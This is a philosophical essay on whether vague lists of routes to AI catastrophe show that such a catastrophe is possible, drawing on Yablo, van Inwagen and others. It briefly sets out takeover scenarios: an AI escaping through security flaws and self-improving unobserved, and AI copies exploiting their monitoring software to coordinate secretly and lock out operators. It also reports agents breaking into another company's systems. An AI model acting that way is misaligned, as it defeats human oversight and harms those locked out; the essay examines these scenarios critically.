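# Does a vague disjunctive scenario establish that AI catastrophe is possible?

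## The argument and the kinds of possibility it could be about

People who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity usually mention ways it might happen, such as engineered viruses or attacks on power grids, and conclude that a catastrophe is possible. They seldom explain any of these scenarios from beginning to end. Critics reply that a scenario without its intermediate steps isn't evidence of anything.

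This dispute raises a general philosophical question about how people can know what could happen when they observe only what does happen. Descartes, for example, argued that the mind could exist without the body, and his readers have asked ever since what justifies such a claim. The field that studies the question is called the epistemology of modality, where "modality" covers what is possible, impossible or necessary. Much of the answer depends on what "possible" means, and people on both sides of the AI debate use the word in more than one sense.

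### The public dispute

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research lab Google Brain, responded about a week later in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, though he did see risks of bias, job losses and concentrated power. He also felt obliged to keep an open mind, and promised to ask people who believed in the extinction risk to explain it. Nello Cristianini, another computer scientist, complained the same year that the signatories had given no tangible scenario.

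Ng has since hardened his position. In a Bloomberg TV interview in September 2026, he accused the industry of reviving a wave of publicity and urged it to work on practical engineering problems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that in New Delhi on 22 October he called talk of AI wiping out humanity ridiculous, because "technology just doesn't work that way". He compared AI with aeroplanes, which engineers cannot control perfectly but now control pretty well because they have spent so long finding and fixing problems.

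In his 2023 letter, Ng described a limit of his own understanding, from which we can't infer much about the world. His 2026 remark that "technology just doesn't work that way" is a claim about the world, so it needs its own support. The aviation comparison provides some, but how much depends on whether people would have the chance to learn from the worst AI failures as they do from plane crashes, which is itself in dispute.

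The warnings that Ng was answering in 2026 were only slightly more detailed than the 2023 statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that coming systems could hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and said that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems act on human values) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton came closest to explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological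 and computer viruses, and carry out devastating cyberattacks. He added that there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to".

Ng and Cristianini complained in 2023 that nobody has explained how AI could cause a catastrophe. This complaint is rare in at least one large body of talk, though it sounds natural for a sceptic to make. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI risk. The current version covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. A group of language models broke each guest's statements into chains of premises leading to a conclusion. The researchers then paired every optimistic chain about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and had the models look for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if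 the two speakers settled any other disagreement first.

In the 7,477 pairs with at least one such clash, 40.1% of the roots were causal, meaning that the speakers disagreed about what leads to what. That is well above the 28.6% expected from the share of causal premises in what the speakers had said. Forecasts accounted for 25.7% of the roots and disputes over values for 11.1%. Disputes over plain facts accounted for 19.0%, about half of what their share of the premises would predict.

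So mechanisms are at the centre of the debate, but the sceptics in this corpus mostly did not say that the other side lacked a mechanism. Truong and colleagues also catalogued the causal stories on each side. The optimistic half lists 38 stories, to which they assigned chains 101 times. Only three of those assignments are to the complaint that believers in doom rely on unknown mechanisms or make mechanisms up when asked. Three more are to a similar charge, that extinction scenarios rest on simple models with no grounding in how AI works. Far more often, the sceptics had a causal story of their own. In ten chains, the story was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and in eight it was that the danger comes from people who misuse AI rather than from AI that acts for itself.

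These counts call for some caution because podcast guests don't represent any particular group, and the totals depend on how the language models separated one story from the next. A speaker can also want a mechanism without saying so. Still, the counts suggest that people who argue the risk is real address a small part of the opposition if they answer only the objection "you have no mechanism".

One of the study's worked examples sets out that charge in full. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims about existential risk from AI lack testable hypotheses and are therefore speculation rather than science. The researchers contrast his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first to argue that AI poses such a risk. Yudkowsky argues that companies train AI systems on computers with internet connections, and that a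 system that understands its situation and can find security flaws will use one to escape. He says it can then improve itself on a computing cluster that nobody watches closely, until it is smart enough to kill everyone. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether such arguments have testable content at all and whether the escape story is coherent.

### The argument, premise by premise

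Here, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, where any of these comes about through AI. The definition covers more than extinction because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), people who study these risks worry at least as much about outcomes that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves defines existential catastrophe by how much value the future loses. The definition here is descriptive, so that people can ask whether an AI catastrophe is possible without first agreeing on how bad it would be. It therefore includes the replacement of humanity by flourishing machines, which might not count as a catastrophe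 under Greaves's approach.

The breadth of the definition matters to the dispute. Ng's challenge in 2023 was about extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", an outcome short of extinction. One of the optimistic chains in the podcast study holds that AI could not cause human extinction, because machines that still depend on human infrastructure would stop working when civilisation collapsed, and some people would survive. Someone could accept that argument and still think an AI catastrophe possible, if the survivors could not reverse the collapse.

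With that in place, the argument behind a list like Hinton's looks like this:

1. People can describe routes A, B and C to AI catastrophe.
2. What people can describe in this way is possible, at least in the case of one of the routes.
3. If one of the routes is possible, AI catastrophe is possible.

Therefore AI catastrophe is possible.

Premise 1 is true, and anyone can check it in the news. Premise 3 is close to a point of logic. If a route R ends in catastrophe C, then C happens in any situation where R happens. The rule is that if R entails C, then ◇R entails ◇C, where ◇ means "it is possible that".

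The rule applies only if the route entails the catastrophe. "An AI designs a lethal virus" does not entail that humanity dies out. Somebody or something must also make the virus and spread it, and it must reach people on remote islands and get past every quarantine. A speaker can close this gap by stipulating that route A is the one in which an AI designs a virus *and the virus kills everyone*. Premise 3 is then safe, but the difficulty has moved to premise 2. That premise now requires the longer scenario to be possible, and the speaker has supported it only by describing the shorter one.

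The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which has two readings. It could be a general principle that whatever people can describe is possible, or a particular claim that at least one of these routes is possible, with the description as evidence. The general principle would settle the matter at once if it were true. The particular claim is more modest, but a listener may fairly ask what about the description makes the route look possible, and the fact that someone can describe it does not answer that question.

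### Vagueness is one thing and disjunction another

Hinton's list is both vague and disjunctive, two features that critics tend to conflate. It is vague because it leaves out how some of the steps would happen, and disjunctive because it offers several routes, only one of which has to work.

Vagueness and disjunction can each occur alone. A mechanic who says that a car will not start because of a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter motor gives a disjunctive account, but not a vague one, because the mechanic could explain each fault in full detail. Yudkowsky's escape story, as the podcast study sets it out, is vague but not disjunctive. It follows a single route and begins with a fair amount of detail about internet connections and security flaws, but it ends with an AI "smart enough to kill everyone" and does not explain how the AI would do it. Defenders of the story reply that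 the vagueness does no harm, because a person can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the moves that lead to it.

The distinction affects what would count as an answer to the critics. Cristianini asked for a tangible scenario, and ten more sketches would not give him one, even if a longer list strengthened the claim that at least one of them would work. Hinton's "countless other ways" is the extreme case because it adds routes without describing them, so premise 1 is not even true of them.

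People who don't believe in the risk can be vague too. In the first version of their study, Truong and colleagues found that speakers stated nearly all of their factual premises but only about half of their causal ones. Ng likewise gives no causal explanation when he says that technology doesn't work that way.

### Four kinds of possibility

The word "possible" in premises 2 and 3 can mean at least four things. The first three below are objective because they concern how the world is or could have been, regardless of what anyone knows. Several of the examples come from *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007, revised 2021), an encyclopedia survey.

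Something is *practically possible* if it could come about from the world as it is. For example, Lisa can fit a beach umbrella and a beach chair into the boot of her car, given that car and those objects. For AI, the relevant circumstances include the systems that people could actually build.

Something is *physically possible* if the actual laws of nature allow it. No passenger can fly from Rome to New York in under three hours today, because no airline has a fast enough aircraft. But the laws of nature don't rule out such a flight, so it is physically possible, though practically impossible for now.

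Something is *metaphysically possible* if it could have been the case in the widest objective sense, perhaps under other laws of nature. Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election but could have won it. But nobody could have worn a dress that was red all over and green all over at the same time, even under other laws of nature.

Something is *epistemically possible* if our knowledge does not rule it out. A woman who has lost her keys says that they might be in the car. She is right to say so even if they are in her coat, because she means that nothing she knows rules out the car.

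The objective kinds sit inside one another. Whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is metaphysically possible. None of these steps runs backwards. (Not everyone accepts the full set. Mallozzi and colleagues mention Sydney Shoemaker, for whom metaphysical and physical possibility coincide, and David Chalmers, who takes metaphysical and logical possibility to coincide.)

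Epistemic possibility falls outside this nesting because it neither entails the other kinds of possibility nor follows from them. For someone who has not worked it out, 17 times 23 might be 401. The product is necessarily 391, so that answer is epistemically possible for that person but impossible in every objective sense. Clinton's victory is objectively possible but not epistemically possible, since it could have happened but everyone knows that it did not.

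Conceivability, the ability to imagine a situation in which a claim is true, does not establish that the laws of nature allow that situation, let alone that it could arise from the present one. For example, we can conceive without contradiction of an object that travels faster than a billion metres per second. Perhaps there could have been a world with different laws in which objects travel that fast, and if so, conceivability was a good guide to the object's metaphysical possibility. But the object is physically impossible, because a billion metres per second is more than three times the speed of light. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general principle about physical or practical possibility.

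### What the conclusion says in each sense

The claim that AI catastrophe is metaphysically possible is nearly trivial. It means only that things could have been such that machines ended human control, perhaps under quite different laws of nature. Ng has no reason to deny this, and very little follows from it. A vague story may be enough to support a claim this weak, although Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher sceptical of claims about remote possibilities, demands far more detail than such a story contains.

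The epistemic reading is also easy to satisfy, for a different reason. Hinton told the BBC that "we don't know what's going to happen" and that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. If that is so, our ignorance is enough to make catastrophe epistemically possible, and the list of viruses and cyberattacks adds almost nothing. Epistemic possibility also depends on what the speaker knows. If Ng really knows that technology cannot behave in this way, catastrophe is not epistemically possible for Ng, even if it is for Hinton. And the fact that our knowledge does not rule out catastrophe does not support a figure like 10%, since it is also compatible with a chance of one in a billion.

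The conclusion begins to have content if "possible" means physically possible. A sceptic then has to argue from physics. One example, from a chain in the podcast study, is that a runaway AI would need more energy and material than the Earth can provide. If that is correct, it rules out routes to catastrophe in which machines take over a planet's resources, but not routes that don't require this, such as a pandemic. Most people would probably grant that no law of nature guarantees human survival, but they would grant it because of what they know about biology and physics, and a storyteller's sketch adds little to that.

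The practical reading is the substantial one, and most of the public quarrel is about it. Coxon and Hubinger both put dates on their warnings. A warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years is a claim about what could come of present companies and the systems they can build, so it can't be defended by saying that no law of physics forbids the event. Sceptics most often say that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which would rule out practical possibility for now but not physical possibility. The four chains that rely on human oversight and kill switches appeal to a barrier that would stop the route partway.

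The relevant evidence here is about particular steps, and some now exists. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, 700 of them according to the Los Angeles Times, broke into another company's systems to solve a problem. Whatever has happened is possible in all three objective senses, so that step is no longer hypothetical. Ng described the incident as a set of engineering problems to solve. He may well be right, but the step is still possible. The incident provides much less evidence about the later steps of a catastrophe, such as how agents like these would hold on to power once people tried to stop them.

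The argument is most misleading when the sense of "possible" changes partway through. A speaker tells a story that supports, at best, metaphysical possibility, and the listener takes it to mean that catastrophe could happen this decade. This is like concluding that an engineer should plan for objects moving at a billion metres per second because we can conceive of them. Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. Showing that no present system could carry out any of Hinton's routes gives a reason to doubt that catastrophe is practically possible today. It does not establish that "technology just doesn't work that way", a much broader claim that covers future systems too.

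## How much detail must be imagined before possibility is shown

The argument from a list of routes needs the premise that at least one of the routes people can describe is possible. Behind that premise is an old idea, which David Hume called an established maxim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He wrote that we conclude a golden mountain may exist because we can picture one, and that we regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because we cannot.

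Hume did not say how much of the golden mountain a person has to imagine. If picturing a yellow slope is enough to show that the mountain is possible, a single sentence about machines taking over is probably enough to show that AI catastrophe is possible. Daniel Dohrn points out in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* that several philosophers who now treat imagination as a guide to possibility expect more detail than that.

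### Yablo's criterion

People make mistakes when they use Hume's maxim. Someone who has never studied chemistry can picture a clear liquid, add the thought that it contains no hydrogen, and conclude that there could be water without hydrogen. But water is H2O, and many philosophers hold that it could not have been anything else. This person has pictured some other liquid that looks like water.

Stephen Yablo tightened the maxim in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). He holds that a claim is conceivable for me if I can imagine a world that I take to verify it. The world must be a complete reality, though I don't have to imagine every detail, and verifying the claim means making it true, not just being compatible with it. Mallozzi and colleagues note that Yablo treats conceivability as evidence of possibility, which further facts can defeat, so a conceivable claim may still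 turn out to be impossible.

On Yablo's definition, a claim is inconceivable for me if I take every world I can imagine to falsify it. A claim is undecidable for me, neither conceivable nor inconceivable, if I can imagine worlds that I don't take to falsify it but none that I take to verify it.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, Fischer and Leon describe scientists around a computer, shouting that it has found a counterexample. Anyone can imagine that scene, but a bug in the program would explain it just as well as a real counterexample. We can also imagine scientists dejected because they have searched and found nothing. We can't tell from either scene whether the conjecture could be false. To show that it could be, we would have to imagine the counterexample itself, or at least something that makes one more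 likely.

David Chalmers draws a related distinction, which Anand Vaidya sets out in the 2015 version of the same encyclopedia survey. A claim is negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out, and positively conceivable if we can construct a scenario detailed enough to verify it. Negative conceivability often comes from ignorance, as it did with the hydrogen. When people say they can imagine AI wiping out humanity, they may mean only that they can't rule it out, without having imagined how it would happen.

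### Van Inwagen's argument

In *Modal Epistemology* (1998), Peter van Inwagen used Yablo's criterion to reach a sceptical conclusion. His targets were mostly arguments in the philosophy of religion that start from premises such as "it is possible that there is a perfect being" or "it is possible that I exist and nothing material exists". Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, reduce his reasoning to two premises. The steps are easier to follow with the first premise split in two:

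1. If something is not actually the case, we can find out for ourselves that it is possible only by imagining a whole, coherent situation in which it is true.
2. To imagine such a situation, we must supply structural detail, meaning a description of the parts and workings of the imagined thing as opposed to its look or its effects.
3. When a claim is remote from everyday life, we cannot supply that detail.

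Therefore we do not know that remote claims are possible.

The words "for ourselves" leave room for testimony, including divine revelation, which van Inwagen does not want to exclude.

Van Inwagen supports the first premise by arguing that to say p is possible is to say that there is "a whole, coherent reality" of which p is an integral part. Picturing p by itself isn't enough, because p might not fit into any such reality. The second premise follows from what "verify" means. A scene with too little detail is compatible with the claim being true or false, so it cannot verify the claim. The third premise is about human limits, and van Inwagen defends it with examples.

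Van Inwagen concludes that we cannot know the remote things are possible, which leaves open whether they are. He sometimes makes the stronger claim that we cannot know *whether* they are possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri observe that his argument doesn't support this claim, since someone might still discover that one of them is impossible.

### Transparent iron and purple cows

Van Inwagen's best-known example is a sheet of solid iron that visible light passes through. It is easy to vividly imagine a Nobel Prize ceremony where the new laureate thanks everyone who supported the long and discouraging search for transparent iron, then holds up something that looks like a piece of glass, and the audience cheers.

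But nothing in the scene makes it true that the object is iron. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), a summary on a philosophy blog, offers two other readings that fit equally well. The scientists may be performing a parody of a Nobel ceremony or have conspired to fool the public. More cheering or a longer speech would not rule out either reading.

Van Inwagen says that the person has imagined a world, but one in which it is neither true that there is transparent iron nor true that there isn't. The imagined speech is therefore no evidence that transparent iron is impossible. In Yablo's terms, the claim is undecidable for the person imagining it. Van Inwagen thinks that to do better, the person would need the kind of detail that condensed-matter physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

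Fischer and Leon's example of an iron bar floating in water illustrates such detail. To make the bar float, one would have to lower its density by changing either its atoms or the size of its unit cells, the repeating blocks of the crystal. A bar made of different atoms would not be iron, because iron is the element with atomic number 26. Larger cells would change the properties that depend on the lattice, and iron's place in the periodic table between manganese and cobalt leaves little room for change anyway. Fischer and Leon don't claim that this proves floating iron impossible, but they think that someone who has merely pictured a floating bar should no longer trust the picture.

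The purple cow is a more surprising case because it sounds harmless. Van Inwagen argues that when philosophers say without hesitation that there could be a naturally purple cow, they have not asked whether any chemically possible purple pigment would work, or whether the genetic code for making it and placing it in the coat would fit coherently into DNA that was still cow DNA. Until someone tries to answer these questions, he says, nobody has in any useful sense imagined a world with purple cows. If Yablo's criterion is right, nobody is even provisionally justified in believing that such cows are possible.

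### What van Inwagen lets us know

Van Inwagen doubts only some claims about possibility. He says he knows that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it was at noon, that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, and that there cannot be liquid wine bottles. He accepts the truths of logic and mathematics, and that whatever is actual is possible. He also accepts what follows from such knowledge together with facts about how the world is put together. For instance, he thinks it reasonable to believe that no moon could be made of cheese.

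Van Inwagen admits that he can't explain how we know about the table. Vallicella, a philosopher who has published notes on the paper, thinks this casts some doubt on whether we do know it. Van Inwagen answers with an analogy to judging distance by eye. People do this well for nearby things, but they once took the sun and moon to be about as far away as the most distant objects on the horizon, because they were relying on their eyes beyond the range at which eyes can judge distance.

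Van Inwagen also attributes philosophers' confidence about remote possibilities to their professional surroundings, to "what his peers will let him get away with saying", in a passage quoted in Visser's *The Limits of Modal Knowledge* (2019). Visser, who is even more sceptical, objects that van Inwagen never draws a line between everyday claims and remote ones. This matters for AI because, without that line, nobody can check whether the claim that a machine takeover is possible counts as everyday or remote.

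### Two stories about AI

Applying van Inwagen's argument to AI extends it beyond his paper, which is about iron, cows and gods. A story of AI catastrophe could be a single sentence, such as "The AI outwits us and takes over."

The vague scenario is very close to the Nobel speech. It describes an outcome, with an AI in charge and humans defeated, and gives only a label for how that came about. The same outcome fits other histories. A group of officers may have seized power and used the AI as a front. Voters may have handed their affairs to a machine that they could still switch off, in which case there is no catastrophe in the sense used here. The storyteller can exclude these histories by insisting that the AI really did outwit everyone and really can't be removed, but this doesn't explain how the AI did it, just as the laureate doesn't explain how the sheet works by insisting that it really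 is iron.

In a longer story, several governments let copies of one AI system run their power grids and payment networks because it does the job more cheaply than people. The copies find a flaw in the software that monitors them and use it to coordinate in secret. One night the copies lock out the human operators. They cut electricity to any region that tries to retake a control room, and after some weeks the governments give in for good.

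Some of these steps need little imagination. Organisations already hand work to software, criminals already lock companies out of their own computers, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The later steps are weaker. The AI needs electricity too, and the story does not explain why engineers can't disconnect the buildings it runs on, by hand if necessary. "The governments give in for good" states the outcome without showing how it comes about, which is what a sceptic would want explained.

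Both stories fail van Inwagen's standard, because nobody can describe a future AI system and the world's reaction to it as thoroughly as a physicist describes a superconductor. Fischer and Leon's standard is looser. They want "reasonably detailed stories" about what would make the claim true, and they expect the right amount of detail to vary with the context, though it must always be more than a description of the scene. The one-sentence story doesn't meet even that standard. The longer one comes closer, and people can identify and investigate the point where it fails. For example, the objection about disconnecting the AI would be weaker if its data centre had its own power station and armed guards under the AI's control.

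The one-sentence story leaves open whether an AI could take over, just as the speech leaves open whether iron could float. A critic who moves from "you haven't shown me how" to "it can't happen" therefore needs a separate argument, such as the one about atoms and unit cells that makes floating iron look doubtful.

### Is AI catastrophe a remote claim?

Van Inwagen's third premise covers only claims that are remote from everyday life. If the claim that AI catastrophe is possible is more like the claim that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, his scepticism doesn't apply to it.

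The claim that AI catastrophe is possible is arguably an ordinary claim about engineering and politics. People die in epidemics, governments lose control of territory, and software does things its owners did not intend. A catastrophe would consist of familiar kinds of events on a very large scale. The iron examples are persuasive largely because iron has a fixed nature, which limits how far it can vary and still be iron. "AI" is a loose name for many sorts of programs, and it is hard to see what in a program's nature would limit it the way atomic number 26 limits iron.

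However, even if we know that each step is possible, the steps may not be possible together. The table could have stood two feet to the left, and a bookcase could have stood in that spot, but not both at once. The longer AI story may have the same problem. An AI could cut off a region's electricity, and an AI could keep running for years, but an AI that runs on that region's electricity can't do both. Van Inwagen demands a *whole* coherent situation in order to catch such conflicts.

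The story also depends on an AI far more capable than any observed so far. One could argue that the difference is only one of degree. Fischer and Leon discuss a similar principle from the philosopher Joshua Rasmussen: if an object could weigh ten pounds, we may believe that it could weigh eleven, because the two weights differ only in quantity. They reply that the object's structure may prevent this, for instance because its frame would collapse. The same reply applies to the step from an AI that can defeat one company's security to an AI that can defeat every government. There may be no obstacle in between, but we can't conclude that just because the difference is one of degree.

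The early steps of an AI catastrophe are near, in van Inwagen's sense, and some have already happened, but the final defeat of all human resistance is much further from anything on which people have been able to check their judgement. His remark about peers is a useful warning here. People will find it easy to believe whatever their colleagues believe about whether a machine takeover is possible, but that ease isn't evidence about AI.

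### From metaphysical to practical possibility

Van Inwagen writes about metaphysical possibility, but the public dispute over AI catastrophe is mostly about practical possibility. His test is harder to pass in one respect when applied to practical possibility, but the person proposing a scenario also has more to draw on.

Showing that an AI catastrophe could happen this decade is harder than showing that one is possible at all, because more of the world has to stay as it is. Van Inwagen concedes that a person trying to imagine transparent iron could perhaps let Planck's constant vary, in a passage quoted in *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, a Finnish paper on the role of experience in modal knowledge. However, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri list "the laws of physics could have been different" among the claims that he says we can't know. Someone who warns of a catastrophe this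 decade can't vary Planck's constant, the number of chip factories, or the fact that power stations have manual switches. The scenario has to start from the present and reach the catastrophe within the decade.

Switching to the claim that AI catastrophe is practically possible doesn't avoid van Inwagen's argument. Whatever is practically possible is also metaphysically possible, so if his argument shows that we don't know AI catastrophe to be metaphysically possible, we don't know it to be practically possible either.

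But we can support practical claims with kinds of evidence that aren't available for claims about perfect beings. Vallicella suggests that he knows his table could stand three inches from the wall because he knows he can move it there, having moved similar furniture before. He concedes that this can't explain what an unrealised possibility is, since an ability is already a matter of what someone *could* do. It still works well enough as a way of gathering evidence, and developers can test what an AI system is able to do in much the same way.

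Fischer and Leon suspect that inferences of this type may be secure only where we can often confirm them by making the possible thing happen. Researchers can stage a break-in on a test network, but they can't stage the permanent defeat of humanity, so for the last steps of a catastrophe scenario they have to rely on imagination or on analogies with smaller events.

### Does possibility get the benefit of the doubt?

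An advocate might answer all of this by shifting the burden of proof, arguing that AI catastrophe counts as possible until somebody shows that it is not, and that nobody has.

One of van Inwagen's two replies to reasoning of this form is a comparison with a map, which the *Precis* describes. The map marks some islands "uninhabitable" but isn't meant to mark every uninhabitable one, so it would be silly to conclude that people could live on every unmarked island. Likewise, although a contradiction shows that something is impossible, the lack of one doesn't show that it is possible. The *Precis* adds Alvin Plantinga's example, "there is a prime number that is also a prime minister", which is impossible but isn't a contradiction in formal logic.

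His other reply, from the textbook *Metaphysics* (2008), is about a "knowno", his name for someone who knows that there is no perfect being. In the argument he is attacking, a perfect being exists necessarily, so if it is possible at all, it exists in every possible world. Neither concept looks absurd. But what anyone knows is true, so if a knowno is possible, there is a possible world without a perfect being, which makes a perfect being impossible. A rule that tells us to presume things possible until someone proves otherwise would have us accept that both are possible, and they can't both be.

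This argument does not carry over directly to an AI catastrophe. Suppose the new knowno is someone who knows that no AI catastrophe ever happens. If such a person is possible, there is a possible world without an AI catastrophe, but there could still be another world with one. Similarly, Clinton lost in 2016 but could have won. The original argument works because a perfect being must exist in every possible world if it exists in any, whereas a catastrophe can happen in some worlds and not in others.

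Fischer and Leon's broader version uses a "modal-knowno", someone who knows that some particular claim is *impossible*. AI catastrophe and someone who knows that it is metaphysically impossible cannot both be possible, on the common assumption that what is metaphysically possible does not vary from one world to another. But it is as easy to imagine a professor announcing a proof that AI catastrophe is impossible as to imagine the catastrophe in outline, so imagining them does not show which one is possible. Fischer and Leon expect most people to reply that they haven't really imagined someone who *knows* this, rather than someone who mistakenly believes it. But anyone who makes that reply has accepted van Inwagen's standard and must apply it to the catastrophe as well.

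With practical possibility the clash is weaker, since what is practically possible depends on circumstances. People in a world that never invented the transistor might know that AI catastrophe is not practically possible for them, and nothing would follow about us. Yet a real clash returns when a story depends on an AI that nothing can stop. Compare two claims:

- People could build an AI that would defeat every safeguard they could build.
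- People could build a safeguard that would stop every AI they could build.

The claim that an AI could overcome any safeguard and the claim that a safeguard could stop any AI are both easy to state, and neither contains an obvious contradiction. But they can't both be true, because that AI and that safeguard would each have to beat the other. A general presumption of possibility would therefore lead us to accept two incompatible claims, as it does with the perfect being. "The AI outwits us" usually means that the AI overcomes whatever people try, so we shouldn't presume that this story is possible. More modest stories, in which an AI gets past the particular safeguards some company has, avoid this objection but still need evidence of their own.

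In any case, some prominent people who warn about AI risk would not presume that a scenario is possible because it is conceivable. The entry *Conceivability* on Arbital, a reference site with many articles about AI alignment, is listed under Eliezer Yudkowsky's name in the site's *By Editor* index. In its example, someone who has not checked 91 for factors can conceive of it as prime and can also conceive of it as composite, but only the second is logically possible, since 91 is 7 times 13. According to the entry, being able to conceive of X without Y shows mainly that a person has separate concepts of X and Y. It doesn't show that X without Y is logically possible, "let alone physically possible". On this view, calling a scenario conceivable just puts it up for discussion, without implying that it is possible or that it is false.

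Yudkowsky and van Inwagen agree on this point, and both reject Hume's maxim. Refuting the maxim therefore does not refute Yudkowsky, whose case for AI risk has to rest on his claims about how AI systems behave.

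## Knowing that something is possible without imagining it in full

Most people would say that a thief could steal their car tonight, though few could explain how the thief would get past the immobiliser. Van Inwagen accepts that we know everyday possibilities like this one, but he can't say how we know them. Several philosophers have tried to explain this, and some of their explanations imply that we can also know possibilities he calls remote.

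### The demand for detail spreads

Van Inwagen says that nobody has properly imagined a purple cow without working out its DNA. In *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, Dohrn argues that the same demand threatens the possibility claims van Inwagen wants to keep, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it did. The table would have had some exact molecular structure there, which nobody can describe. Dohrn takes this point from the philosopher Heimir Geirsson, who also applied it to the claim that Kennedy could have died a natural death. Imagining that in full would mean working out a different American history, including whether Jackie Kennedy still married Aristotle Onassis.

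Geirsson infers that the standard is too high, and that imagining something always gives at least some support for its possibility. Dohrn disagrees, because we can imagine winning a medal for refuting Goldbach's conjecture, and that gives us no evidence that the conjecture could be false. Dohrn also finds the question about cow DNA worrying, but not the one about Onassis, and wants a theory that explains the difference.

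The explanation starts from Yablo's point that we can imagine a tiger with some definite number of stripes without imagining any particular number. Leaving the number of stripes open is harmless, but if we could leave any detail open, we could imagine transparent iron just by assuming that its atoms are arranged in some suitable way. Dohrn proposes that we may leave a detail open when the imagined case is similar enough to actual cases for us to assume that the detail works out as it did there. People have moved countless tables without their molecules preventing it, and most of Kennedy's contemporaries died of natural causes. For the cow, the best precedent Dohrn found is the mandrill, a primate with bright red and blue skin. It is a better precedent than a purple butterfly, but Dohrn doesn't claim that it settles the matter.

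Dohrn has no rule for how close a precedent must be, and concedes that people often misuse analogies. Still, the proposal explains why some disputes about possibility last so long. People who already believe in immaterial minds will find a disembodied person fairly similar to things that exist, and other people won't. Similarly, people who think today's AI systems already plan and pursue goals will probably see a scheming superintelligence as more of the same, while those who think the systems only imitate text will probably find it alien.

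By Dohrn's standard, the longer story about power grids can leave out how the copies lock out the human operators, because criminals have done the same to many companies. It still has to explain how the AI keeps its own electricity on, because that has no precedent.

### Whole worlds and distance from actuality

Van Inwagen argues that to call something possible is to say that it belongs to a whole, coherent reality, and infers that we must imagine such a reality. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that there may be no such realities. They define a possible world as a possible state of affairs so specific that it settles every question, and they compare worlds with instants of time. Events take up stretches of time, but every stretch might divide into shorter ones without end, so that there are no instants. Likewise, every possibility might allow further detail, so that none is complete. We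 could then hardly be required to imagine a complete one.

They also object that, even if something is possible exactly when it is true in some possible world, we can't tell from this equivalence which of the two we learn first. A whole number is even exactly when the next one is odd, but nobody has to check that 15 is odd before calling 14 even. If anything, they think, we learn about possible worlds from what we already know to be possible, because philosophers define these worlds in terms of possibility.

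These objections weaken van Inwagen's theoretical reason for demanding so much detail more than they weaken his examples. The crowd at the Nobel ceremony could be cheering for fake iron whether or not there are possible worlds, so the scene is still poor evidence.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri themselves keep a weaker version of his conclusion. They argue that the more a situation differs from the actual world, the harder it generally is to know that it is possible. If we suppose that someone drinks one more cup of coffee today, we can hold almost everything else fixed, including the laws of nature. We can even say a good deal about a universe containing only two metal spheres that orbit each other, since we can use the actual laws to work out how they would move. But if we suppose a universe in which everything divides into smaller parts forever, we don't know which laws to assume, so we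 struggle to work out what else would be true there.

They think this may be reason enough to stop arguing about the remotest possibilities, which is close to what van Inwagen recommends. But they don't conclude that such possibilities are unknowable, since many facts are hard to know but still knowable. They also measure remoteness differently. Science textbooks describe many situations that are far from everyday life but allowed by the known laws.

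On their measure, AI catastrophe is less remote than it sounds, because the laws of nature, human biology and the layout of power grids can all stay as they are. The main change is to the AI, so the scenario needs to describe the AI in the most detail. Present systems are only a partial guide to what a far more capable one would do.

### From the actual to the possible

The simplest way to learn that something is possible is to see it happen. Whatever is actual is possible, so someone who sees a cup on the left side of a table can infer that the cup can be there. In the 2015 version of the encyclopedia survey, Vaidya uses this example to show that the rule does not explain how we know the cup could have been on the right.

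The rule does not require knowing the mechanism. Surgeons in the 1840s knew that ether could make a patient unconscious because they had watched it happen, long before anyone could explain how. But something that is possible in practice can stop being possible when circumstances change. In 1990 a passenger could fly from London to New York in three and a half hours, but no airline has offered that since Concorde retired in 2003.

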